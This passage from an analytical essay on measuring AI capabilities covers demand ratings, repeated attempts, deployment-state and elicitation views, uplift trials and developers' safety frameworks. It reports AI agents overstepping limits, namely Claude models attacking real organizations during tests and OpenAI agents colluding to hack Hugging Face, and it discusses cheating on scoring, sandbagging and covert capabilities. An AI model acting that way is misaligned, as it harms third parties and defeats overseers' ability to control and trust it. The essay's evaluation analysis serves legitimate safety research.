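These figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. The demand ratings had little or no advantage on familiar material, but they held up better on new material. The probabilities estimated from them were also close to the observed success rates, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, describes the result as about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure probably comes from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not the percentage of correct predictions.

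This is good evidence that the ratings capture something general about tasks. The evidence is weaker for the most capable models on unfamiliar tasks, where evaluators of dangerous capabilities most need it. For o1, the most accurate model in the study, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute such drops partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models still often succeeded at level 5. The 15 models are also well behind the leading models of late 2026. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies a similar method with eight dimensions to newer systems, including two Gemini 3 models. Their profiles had much the same shape, with language near the top and planning near the bottom, and differed mainly in overall level.

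### Repeated attempts and the reliability a danger requires

A curve gives the chance of success on one attempt, but many users can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a 10% chance per attempt, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success, and 29 attempts give 95%. At d = 6, where Q and R had chances of 2% and 27%, ten attempts would raise these to about 17% and 96%.

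M solved 22 of 100 tasks in row B with one attempt at each. If attempts were independent and each had a 22% chance of success, M would solve about 92 tasks with ten attempts at each. In row C it had ten attempts and tools as well, and it solved 48. M's chances must therefore be very uneven across tasks. It solves some easily and has little chance on many others, however often it tries. Evaluators should report results task by task, because an average success rate doesn't show how much repetition will help.

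A single success may be a fluke, as Boylan notes in *Abilities and Success*, but a fluke can be enough for an attacker. The reliability an attacker needs depends on the consequences of a failure and on whether the attacker can recognize a success.

An attacker who has a copy of the target program on his own computer can run an exploit a thousand times and see at once whether it works, so a 1% chance of success per attempt is enough. A failed attempt against a live network with alert defenders may give him away. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success and each failure has a 50% chance of getting him locked out. His overall chance of success is about 18%, even if he keeps trying until he succeeds or is locked out. Reliability also matters more if each trial takes weeks in a laboratory, or if the user is a novice who can't tell the one correct answer from nine plausible wrong ones.

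Reliability matters even more in long tasks. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time will complete all 20 about 36% of the time. If it can check each step and repeat a failed one once, the figure rises to about 95%. Even a very low rate can be too high for harm that a model might cause in ordinary use. If one request in 100,000 leads to dangerous advice, ten million requests will produce about a hundred such cases.

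### Where to draw the line

An official who has to approve or refuse a release needs a threshold. The graded view allows one, but she must choose both the level of demand that worries her and the chance of success that counts as enough. Q succeeds 90% of the time at d = −0.2, 50% of the time at d = 2 and 10% of the time at d = 4.2, so the hardest tasks that Q "can" do could be at any of these levels, depending on the reliability she requires. The 50% convention is convenient for comparing models, but it has no special connection with danger, and 10% or less would be a better choice for the attacker with his own copy of the program.

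She should also expect the line to be imprecise. If M's 100 tasks are a random sample of a larger class, a score of 48 is compatible with a true success rate from about 38% to 58%, so it would be unwise to let a release depend on the two tasks by which M missed the developer's mark.

The objection that nobody knows which demands matter is harder to answer. Voudouris and colleagues admit that there is no mature theory of what makes a mathematical problem or a cyber attack difficult for a language model. They regard developing one as the main scientific task ahead, and point out that people made useful thermometers while still holding the wrong theory of heat. ADeLe's predictions suggest that scales borrowed largely from human psychology are a reasonable start. But a curve can mislead if it leaves out a demand. If M is tested only on programs in a common programming language, a curve based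 on the length of the attack may not predict how well M does on programs in a rare language.

Evaluators can't safely measure the curve for the most dangerous tasks, such as designing a pathogen. Voudouris and colleagues propose measuring success on harmless tasks that share the relevant demands and extrapolating to the dangerous ones. They compare this to how engineers estimate the strength of a material without loading it until it breaks. They concede that "the primary scientific challenge" is finding demands that harmless and dangerous tasks really share.

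Engineers can rely on gentle tests because they or others have broken many samples of similar materials and know how the gentle results relate to the breaking point. Evaluators can do something similar in cybersecurity by fitting a curve to results on easy exploits and checking it against hard ones in an isolated network, but they have no such check for pathogens. Moving from harmless to dangerous tasks may also change a model's incentives as well as the demands of the task, because models are often trained to refuse dangerous requests. Extrapolation is therefore more convincing for a helpful-only version than for the deployed model.

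Harmless tests give stronger evidence about a dangerous task when the model fails them than when it passes. If a model, given a fair chance, can't follow a harmless laboratory procedure of 20 steps, it is unlikely to manage a dangerous one that needs the same skills and more. If it does follow the harmless procedure, the dangerous one may still require knowledge or judgement that the tests didn't cover. The evaluator then has a reason for concern but only a rough idea of the model's chance of success.

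## Ability of the system as deployed

The public uses M only as part of a product that also includes the developer's standing instructions, filters, tools and limits on who may use it. On one view, evaluators should therefore judge M in its *deployment state*, the set-up in which it is running, and the score that matters is the one in row A of M's table.

### The case for judging the product

A model can cause harm only when someone runs it and acts on its output, and most people who do so will use the product. For an official who wants to know what ordinary users could get from M next month, the relevant result is the 3 tasks solved in row A. The 71 tasks solved in row D would be relevant if someone stole the weights.

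Judging the product can also give a higher figure, because many products include web search or a way to run code, which a plain test leaves out. M's helpful-only version went from 22 tasks to 48 when it had tools and ten attempts, so an evaluator who tests a model without the product's tools may understate what its users can do. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) cites guidance from the US standards institute NIST that evaluations should mimic the expected context of use. Harding and Sharadin likewise want tests to have *ecological validity*, meaning that they resemble the situations in which people will use the ability. For example, if a model will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies, its test should include many such reviews.

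Access limits belong in the claim because they can change the answer as much as a filter does. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the working exploits that M writes, independently each time. A user who can obtain 100 exploits from M has about a 63% chance that at least one gets past the filter. If the developer closes an account after five blocked answers, the chance falls to about 5% per account, even though the model and the filter are the same. A report that ignored such measures would also give a developer with excellent safeguards the same result as one with none.

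Harding and Sharadin explain how to adapt their definition to a particular deployment. Evaluators choose test items like those the model will receive, and hold fixed whatever users can't change. In an ordinary web application, users can change only the prompt, and in some customer-service products they can only choose from a menu of questions. When checking whether the model is trying to do the task, evaluators alter the input only in ways that could happen in that deployment.

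On this approach, a model that has memorized its answers may have an ability in one deployment that it lacks in general. Kevin, the supposed expert on Ming vases, could work successfully for an auctioneer who handled only vases Kevin had already seen. He would start making mistakes as soon as the auctioneer took on new stock, even though he had not changed. A claim about a deployed system can likewise stop being true if users ask for different things or the developer changes the system after release.

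### A perfect filter

Harding and Sharadin also imagine a content filter that never fails. Whenever the model is about to produce a certain kind of harmful output, the filter stops it from reaching the user. They conclude that the model and filter together lack the ability to produce such output, but that the model keeps the general ability. The model lacks a "deployment-specific" ability, because the filter masks the general one.

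If M's developer added a perfect filter to row A, the product's score would drop from 3 to 0, but the developer's logs would still contain three working exploits that M wrote and no user received. These logs would be direct evidence that M can still do the task. The perfectly trained refuser is a harder case because it never writes an exploit that could serve as evidence.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that real filters sometimes fail. But even a filter that stopped every working exploit might not stop every user from getting one. A programmer could ask M a series of ordinary questions about how a program handles its memory and then write the exploit himself. The filter would not have failed, since M never produced an exploit. The system would be unable to write an exploit, but its help might be the only reason the programmer could write one.

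### Where the model ends

The filter case assumes that the model and the filter are separate, but one could also call the whole product "the model". Harding and Sharadin follow the usual convention, which counts only the architecture and weights as the model, and propose a rule for choosing among such conventions, which they call the *fixed point* perspective. To the extent that evaluators hold a feature of the set-up fixed in all their evaluations of a model, it makes sense to count it as part of the model, and to count the features they vary as background conditions.

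Harding and Sharadin don't count the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, as part of the model, because evaluators sometimes vary it, although developers train each model with a particular one. They cite work by Mirchandani and colleagues, who improved language models' results on a set of abstract puzzles by splitting up the text differently.

By this rule, M's filter is a background condition, because the evaluators used it in row A and removed it in the other rows. For a product team that only tests the finished service, the filter would be present in every test and so would be part of the model. When the product team says that M cannot write exploits and a researcher says that it can, they may be substituting different systems for S. This is not a problem if both say what they mean by "M".

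However, this rule makes the boundary depend on evaluators' habits. A developer who never tested M without the filter could count the filter as part of M and report that M lacks the ability. The report would be accurate, but readers could not tell that the result depended entirely on the filter. A feature can also stay the same in every test but vary in use. For example, every test might allow an hour of computing time when customers can buy a day. It would be safer to count a feature as part of the model only if it also stays fixed in the situations the claim is meant to cover.

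### What a user can do with the model

Harding and Sharadin distinguish "M is able to do X" from a claim about a user, U:

*U is able to do X using M.*

They note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that cannot create it alone. They leave open how claims about what a model can do alone relate to claims about what people can do with it, but neither kind of claim implies the other. A model that fails at a whole task may still manage the one step a user needs help with. Conversely, a model may contain the knowledge needed for a task that its user still can't do, because she doesn't know what to ask, can't recognize a wrong answer or lacks the manual skill.

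Biology provides a real example of the second kind of gap. According to METR (2026), in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This result did not show whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work she could not otherwise do. That depends on the novice as well as the model, so a claim about what users can do with a model has to specify their training, money and time.

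### The argument for measuring uplift

Even a true claim that U can do X using M may not be a reason to worry about M, because U might have managed X with a search engine. For this reason many evaluators try to measure *uplift*, the amount that a model adds to what a person could already do. Gupta and colleagues define it for weapons as the increase in a non-expert's ability, relative to public tools alone, that is attributable to the model. In its simplest form:

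uplift = P(U does X with M and public tools) − P(U does X with public tools only)

The difference can be negative if the model misleads people or wastes their time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term partly because the term does not specify the direction of the effect.

The argument for uplift is good if the decision is whether to release M, since the release is responsible only for harm that would not have happened without it. But the result depends on which public tools the baseline includes. If it includes rival chatbots, each of five companies could correctly report that its own model adds almost nothing, even if the five together had made the task much easier. A comparison with the internet alone instead measures what language models in general add. Evaluators therefore need to state the baseline as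 carefully as the model's set-up.

### A trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave each of them four hours of training in using language models. They then randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen for dangerous content.

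The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus. The researchers supplied a laboratory and a goal for each task but no instructions, and the assessors did not know which group had produced the results. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

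By the formula above, the measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points, but this estimate is imprecise because there were only nine successes in total. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They estimate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

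Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore likely, but there was no sign in the trial of the large benefit that might have been expected from the models' test scores.

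Novices with access to language models do much better when the task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access raised novices' accuracy on such biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. In the laboratory study, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that people needed to watch someone do the work. Hong and colleagues also think that participants may have struggled to use the models well. Two in five of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse.

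The models were also part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial is therefore better evidence about novices using mid-2025 models than about novices in general. It also doesn't exactly describe a public product of that time, because the classifiers were off. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

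### Judging the system before and after safeguards

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, ran a larger study that tested written plans instead of laboratory work. They report that 527 people with limited training wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though the group sizes in their table add up to 531. One group used only a search engine, and a second used an unreleased model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

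The researchers counted an improvement as material if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Yet experts judged that the model had given expert-level instruction in all four fields, in 19% to 69% of cases depending on the field. The quality of the model's answers therefore poorly predicted how much they helped.

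Amazon then trained the model further on examples aimed at the problems the study had found, and updated its content moderation system. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they tested it again. Supporters of the deployment view want this kind of retest, since the first result would have been misleading about the product that people eventually got. But Amazon changed the weights and the filter together, so the second result doesn't show how much of the protection would remain without the filter. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so both results are about what experts expected to work.

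### Tests that were not what they seemed

Evaluators can describe a deployment state wrongly, as several did in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests. In September, a longer account from Anthropic added a fourth incident. An outside partner had built all the tests, in which the model was given a fictional hacking exercise and told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misconfiguration, it did have internet access. The models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released products, as is usual in such tests.

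The consequences differed between models. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model broke into other organizations' accounts and stopped when it recognized that they were real. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought the models could have had internet access. It later discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts from tests with access, which contained the fourth incident.

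Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real targets for part of the simulation and attacked them. By September it had concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model mostly behaved as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A correct description of the test might therefore not have prevented the harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions even though the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

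OpenAI made a different mistaken assumption. In July 2026 it launched tens of thousands of agents (models working through long tasks with tools) on a set of hacking exercises, intending each to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

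Many of the tasks in the exercises were impossible, which their designers had not intended, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. The agents also wrongly assumed that the scoring system would check how they had reached their answers. METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. The details are less certain than the main events, because METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and were missing a small part of the communications.

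METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. An accurate measurement of one isolated agent's abilities would therefore have understated what the agents running that week could do together. The error concerned S as well as C, because the relevant subject had become a group of several hundred agents.

These events count against a narrow version of the deployment view, that only the public product matters. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that did most to drive the attack was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. An assessment of OpenAI's products would not have covered it. A test environment also has its own tools, safeguards and access to the outside world, so a model running there is in a deployment state that someone needs to assess.

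Despite these events, it can still make sense to judge a model's ability relative to a deployment. Anthropic found that the classifiers it ships with one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents, which supports counting safeguards when judging a product. A model with no internet access still cannot break into a company over the internet, but that claim didn't apply to the tests Anthropic's partner was running. On Lewis's account, the facts behind a "can" or "cannot" are true by definition. Evaluators have no such guarantee, so their claims about ability in given circumstances are only as reliable as their descriptions of those circumstances. Before a test, they can check for themselves that the environment is cut off and that the tasks can be solved, then report which conditions they checked and which they took on trust.

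## Ability under the best available elicitation

The public product built on M solves 3 of the 100 tasks. After removing the safeguards, adding tools and fine-tuning the weights on 500 worked solutions, evaluators got M to solve 71. Many people who work on AI risk think the higher figure is the better guide to what M can do, because users find ways around filters, thieves may steal weights, and some developers publish their weights. On this view, evaluators should report what people could get M to do with the best *elicitation* available, meaning the best prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning.

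### The Codex definition

An early statement of the view comes from OpenAI. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, a model that writes computer programs. They suspected that Codex sometimes wrote worse code than it could have, and to show this they had to define what it could do. They count a model as capable of a task X if it has the "(possibly latent) capacity" to perform X. That only replaces one word with a near synonym, so most of the content is in two conditions, either of which is enough:

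- Someone can get the model to do X by rewording the prompt, by fine-tuning it on much less data than its original training used, by editing its internals directly, or by some other technique that draws on latent capabilities and doesn't add new ones.
- The model can do some other task, Y, and we know that it has to do X in order to do Y.

Chen and colleagues gave Codex 158 programming problems. In some runs, three solved examples came before each problem, and their solutions were either correct or contained a subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one step too early. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little. They concluded from the gap that Codex was capable of better code in the runs with buggy examples too.

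This is an inference from success in one set of circumstances to a capability in another. Chen and colleagues consider a different explanation, that the buggy examples were so unlike anything in the training data that Codex could not write good code after them. They think this unlikely, because Codex was trained on public code, which is full of such bugs. If they are right, Codex was still able to write good code after the buggy examples, even though its output did not show it.

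The fine-tuning condition is harder to apply than it looks. Even a small amount of data can add something new, since one sentence is enough to teach a model a password. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each, while its general-purpose predecessor, GPT-3, solved none. But OpenAI trained Codex on 100 billion tokens, about a third as many as it had used for GPT-3. That isn't "much less data", so Codex's score doesn't show that GPT-3 had a latent capacity to program.

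The condition about Y has a different problem, which is that people who observe only a model's outputs rarely know that doing Y requires doing X. Suppose M exploits a flaw in a program but names the wrong line when asked where the flaw is. M may not have needed to locate the flaw to exploit it, because it might have sent the program random inputs until the program crashed, then built an exploit from the crash. Observers know at most that the model did something from which an answer to X follows, and the model may be unable to work out that answer. If it could, prompting or fine-tuning should usually bring the answer out, and the other condition would already apply.

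A model may use information in its plans that it can't put into words, much as people follow rules of grammar they can't state. A model that can attack a flaw is dangerous whether or not it can describe the flaw. In that case, though, an official should worry about the attack, which the evaluators have already seen.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, use the word *affordances* for the resources and opportunities that a system has for affecting the world, such as internet access. They then distinguish three sets of capabilities:

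- *Contextual capabilities* are what the system could do right now, with its present affordances.
- *Reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with any further affordances it could eventually obtain from where it is.
- *Absolute capabilities* are what it could do given any hypothetical affordances, whether or not it could obtain them.

A chatbot saved in cold storage has an absolute capability for conversation, but not a contextual or reachable one, because it can't load itself onto a computer. Sharkey and colleagues also imagine a model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. Addition is a reachable capability for this model, though not a contextual one, because it could use an online calculator.

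Reachability, like Maier's potentiality, depends on what the system can get for itself. Other people carry out elicitation, so M's 71 tasks are not reachable in this sense. Solving them may not be among its absolute capabilities either. Sharkey and colleagues hold that new affordances leave absolute capabilities unchanged, while training can increase them. The original M was absolutely capable of solving 71 tasks only if the worked solutions drew on a skill it already had.

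The distinction between reachable and contextual capabilities matters most for agents with some freedom to act. When about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate in July 2026, they turned a reachable capability into a contextual one. Sharkey and colleagues sensibly recommend an audit before anyone expands a system's affordances, but the July agents expanded their own. An evaluator therefore also needs to ask what a system could get hold of without permission.

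### The argument from inability

Suppose a developer's best people spend months trying to get M to do X, and M still fails. The developer may then argue:

1. Our evaluators could not get M to do X.
2. Every method open to a user of M was also open to our evaluators.
3. So no user will get M to do X.

This argument is attractive because one result covers everyone with fewer resources than the evaluators, and it doesn't depend on a filter that someone may break or remove. The argument relies on the relative view's point that adding facts, such as an amateur's lack of money, never creates an ability.

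The conclusion strictly follows only if the evaluators tried every set-up that a user could try. In practice they try a small sample, so the developer must also assume that the evaluators would have found whatever users will find. This assumption can be false even if every evaluator is far more skilled than every user. If each of 100 professionals independently has a 1% chance of finding a prompt that works, there is a 37% chance that none of them finds one. If each of 100,000 users independently has a 0.01% chance, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and that user can post the prompt for everyone else.

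So the developer has to compare the evaluators with all the relevant users combined. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* compares them by labour and skill. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model, and its members are probably more skilled. The red team can also learn about better methods as the public discovers them.

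### Elicitation against people and against the model

Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that gives an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be, for example, the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a program) that a model inserts into a company's code each month. The evaluators build similar programming tasks, try to get the model to insert as many backdoors as it can, and use the results to estimate how many it might insert at the company.

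The real figure might be higher than the test figure for two reasons, each of which calls for a different kind of elicitation. *Human-bounding elicitation* sets an upper limit on what people could achieve by changing the model or interacting with it. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* sets an upper limit on what the model might do because something in its real inputs "unlocks" dangerous behaviour that the test did not. This can happen without anyone attacking the model. For example, a model that was sandbagging might perform badly on 100 test programs and well on a real one. In both cases, evaluators replace something they don't trust with a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous. A red team stands in for malicious users, and a specially prompted or fine-tuned version of the model stands in for the model at its worst.

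Evaluators can judge a red team fairly easily by comparing its size, skills and budget with those of the people it represents, but a stand-in for the model is much harder to judge. One common method is to prompt a helpful-only version of the model. The developer first lists reasons the model might underperform, such as sandbagging, an aversion to harmful tasks, or a habit of imitating what a person would write. Training the model to follow requests should remove any of these that also appear during that training. Aversion to harm would probably appear if the training includes some dangerous requests. Sandbagging might appear only in the few tests that matter most, in which case the training would not remove it.

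The other common method is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself and test it on examples it hasn't seen. This works if the model underperforms during fine-tuning and the training penalizes the underperformance. Either condition may fail. Suppose a developer trains on five dangerous tasks and tests on five others, including collusion between models. A model that underperforms only on collusion will still do so after training. Human graders also can't penalize underperformance they don't recognize, and human demonstrations may teach the model a worse method than its own. To illustrate the problem with demonstrations, Redwood Research cites a research engineering test in which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did.

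We need to distinguish the two kinds of elicitation to know how much a negative result covers. If a red team tries hard to break into programs with M and fails, this is good evidence that criminals of similar skill would fail too. It is much weaker evidence about how M itself would behave if M had a reason to underperform for the red team.

### Whose effort sets the standard

Different people would get different results from M. A lone amateur can probably do little more than try prompts on the public product. A well-funded group with tools and stolen weights could write its own worked solutions and get close to the score of 71. If M's developer published the weights, the best result would also depend on later work by programmers around the world, including the scaffolding that raised the score to 83 after a year.

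Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines the relevant people differently for each danger. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, they are individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new types, they are a well-resourced team, for instance one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. If models could automate research in key fields, the relevant people would include teams backed by the most powerful states. In each case, Anthropic recommends that developers consider both use of the product and theft of the weights.

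This seems the right way to set a standard for misuse. An evaluator who asks what a particular group could do with M can give her testers a similar budget, similar tools and more skill. If she asks what "anyone" could do, she has no idea when to stop testing. She also needs to ask whether the group could tell when M had succeeded. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Codex further on stand-alone functions, and it then solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, the same model produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of them. A user who could not test those 100 programs, and had to choose the one to which the model gave the highest average probability, would have solved 44.5%.

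Ability under the best available elicitation is hardest to test when a model's weights are published, because anyone can then try to elicit more from it. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can at least test again when methods improve.

Developers can also check whether their red team is as good as the people it represents. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed in October. The company had built an automated system and compared the system's findings with those from bounties run on its biological weapons filters between April and September.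 Making this comparison is better than assuming that the professionals are stronger. But it only covers getting past filters, which is one part of getting a model's best work out of it, and the hundreds of people in a bounty programme may be less able than the state-sponsored teams that Anthropic also wants to stay ahead of.

### What the safety frameworks require

Anthropic's policy names the people to worry about but no longer has an explicit rule on elicitation. According to its changelog, the original 2023 policy called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation. In 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, reasoning that specific methods go out of date. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. In it, Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk,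 with capability evaluations as an example, but leaves evaluators to decide how hard to try.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, requires evaluators to approximate what the relevant adversary could get out of the model, using a version that rarely refuses and the best scaffolding available at the time. They also fine-tune it if, for instance, OpenAI plans to release the weights. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound on its capability.

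*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite in August, after finding that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI kept using its existing framework in the meantime. Its *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, saying that "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This ability claim is unusually complete for an official announcement, though a reader would still want to know which tools and what access.

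The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* focus on the systems that people are likely to build, so evaluators try to give a model suitable scaffolding and other additions when they test it. Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) agree to match the elicitation that the relevant misusers could realistically manage, as well as the expected context of use, including its tools and scaffolding. They also agree to reduce the risk of sandbagging. The Code therefore draws on both the deployment view and the elicitation view, which is reasonable because a product's own tools may bring out more ability than a red team's do.

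| Framework | Whose effort or use sets the standard | Methods it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Threat actors, who differ with the danger | Capability evaluations, with no set method of elicitation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The adversary in the threat model | Low-refusal version, best scaffolding, fine-tuning where access allows |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Systems that people will probably build | Scaffolding and other additions |
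| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Realistic misusers and the expected context of use | Scaffolding, tools, prompting, fine-tuning |

None of these documents requires the best elicitation conceivable. Even so, companies may do less than their frameworks suggest. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an early 2025 essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues that developers should fine-tune a version of each model for each dangerous task and test that version. OpenAI was the only leading company that had committed to doing this, and there was limited public evidence that it had followed through. The framework OpenAI adopted that April made fine-tuning depend on the access users would have.

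A reader of the essay objected that the most capable version of a model usually doesn't exist when the company releases it, because other people later fine-tune the model and build better scaffolding for it. The author largely agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have specialized versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Anyone with enough computing power could fine-tune them, and a filter on OpenAI's website could not protect them. Before the release, OpenAI researchers therefore did what they thought a capable attacker might do. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues call this method *malicious fine-tuning* in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

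They first trained the larger model to stop refusing harmful requests. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, to make it as capable as they could in two fields. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web during training. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a system and retrieve hidden text.

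The fine-tuned versions did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, whose weights were not public and which the company had rated below its "High" capability level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance what was possible. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

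This is a strong form of the argument from inability, because few attackers know as much about training OpenAI's models as OpenAI does, and fine-tuning ruled out the objection that the model had only refused. But the result covers only the methods available in mid-2025, and the tests only approximate real attacks. If someone later found a better method, OpenAI could not withdraw the models, because thousands of people would have copies.

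### What a failure to elicit shows

Critics point out that a failure to elicit an ability never proves the model lacks it, since a better prompt or another week of training might have worked. But officials seldom have proof, and they can act on good evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the evaluators would have been to succeed if the model had the ability.

Researchers can test their elicitation methods by training a model to perform badly unless its prompt contains a password, and then seeing whether the methods recover the hidden performance without the password. If the methods work on several models that hide their abilities in different ways, they are more likely to work on a model that sandbags of its own accord. Redwood Research points out two weaknesses in this evidence. A model that learned to sandbag by itself might do so differently from one that people trained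 to underperform. The test also works only for a level of performance that someone has already observed, so it can't show whether the methods would bring out an ability that nobody has seen.

Developers sometimes underestimate their models. When one of OpenAI's unreleased models took part in the Hugging Face attack, the company's monitoring was not running on it. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Such mistakes usually cause harm in this way, by leading people to leave out a safeguard.

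The same concern applies to harm that a model might cause without any malicious user. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment is low. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the abilities they would need to do harm without being noticed. Anthropic lists as one limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

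METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR also found the report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

So METR's conclusion about catastrophic risk at Anthropic rested largely on a claim about what the company's models could not do. That is a legitimate basis while the claim is true, and METR had access to material that the public did not. But the claim depends on generalization-bounding elicitation, the kind whose quality is hardest to judge, and it will become weaker as the models improve. If the models acquired the missing abilities, Anthropic would have to rely on its safeguards and alignment training,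 in which METR had less confidence.

### How much help is too much

The opposite objection is that, with enough elicitation, every model is able to do everything. Almost any model will output an exploit if the prompt contains a finished one. Vetter's iterated potentiality was too broad in a similar way. The definition of absolute capabilities is also too broad, because one hypothetical affordance is access to a much better model that does the work.

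The Codex definition deals with this by limiting the amount of data and excluding techniques that add new capabilities. That is the right kind of limit for a question about the nature of the model, though it is hard to tell when a technique has crossed it. Someone assessing misuse needs the limit less, because an attacker doesn't care whether fine-tuning revealed M's skill or created it, as long as he can afford the fine-tuning.

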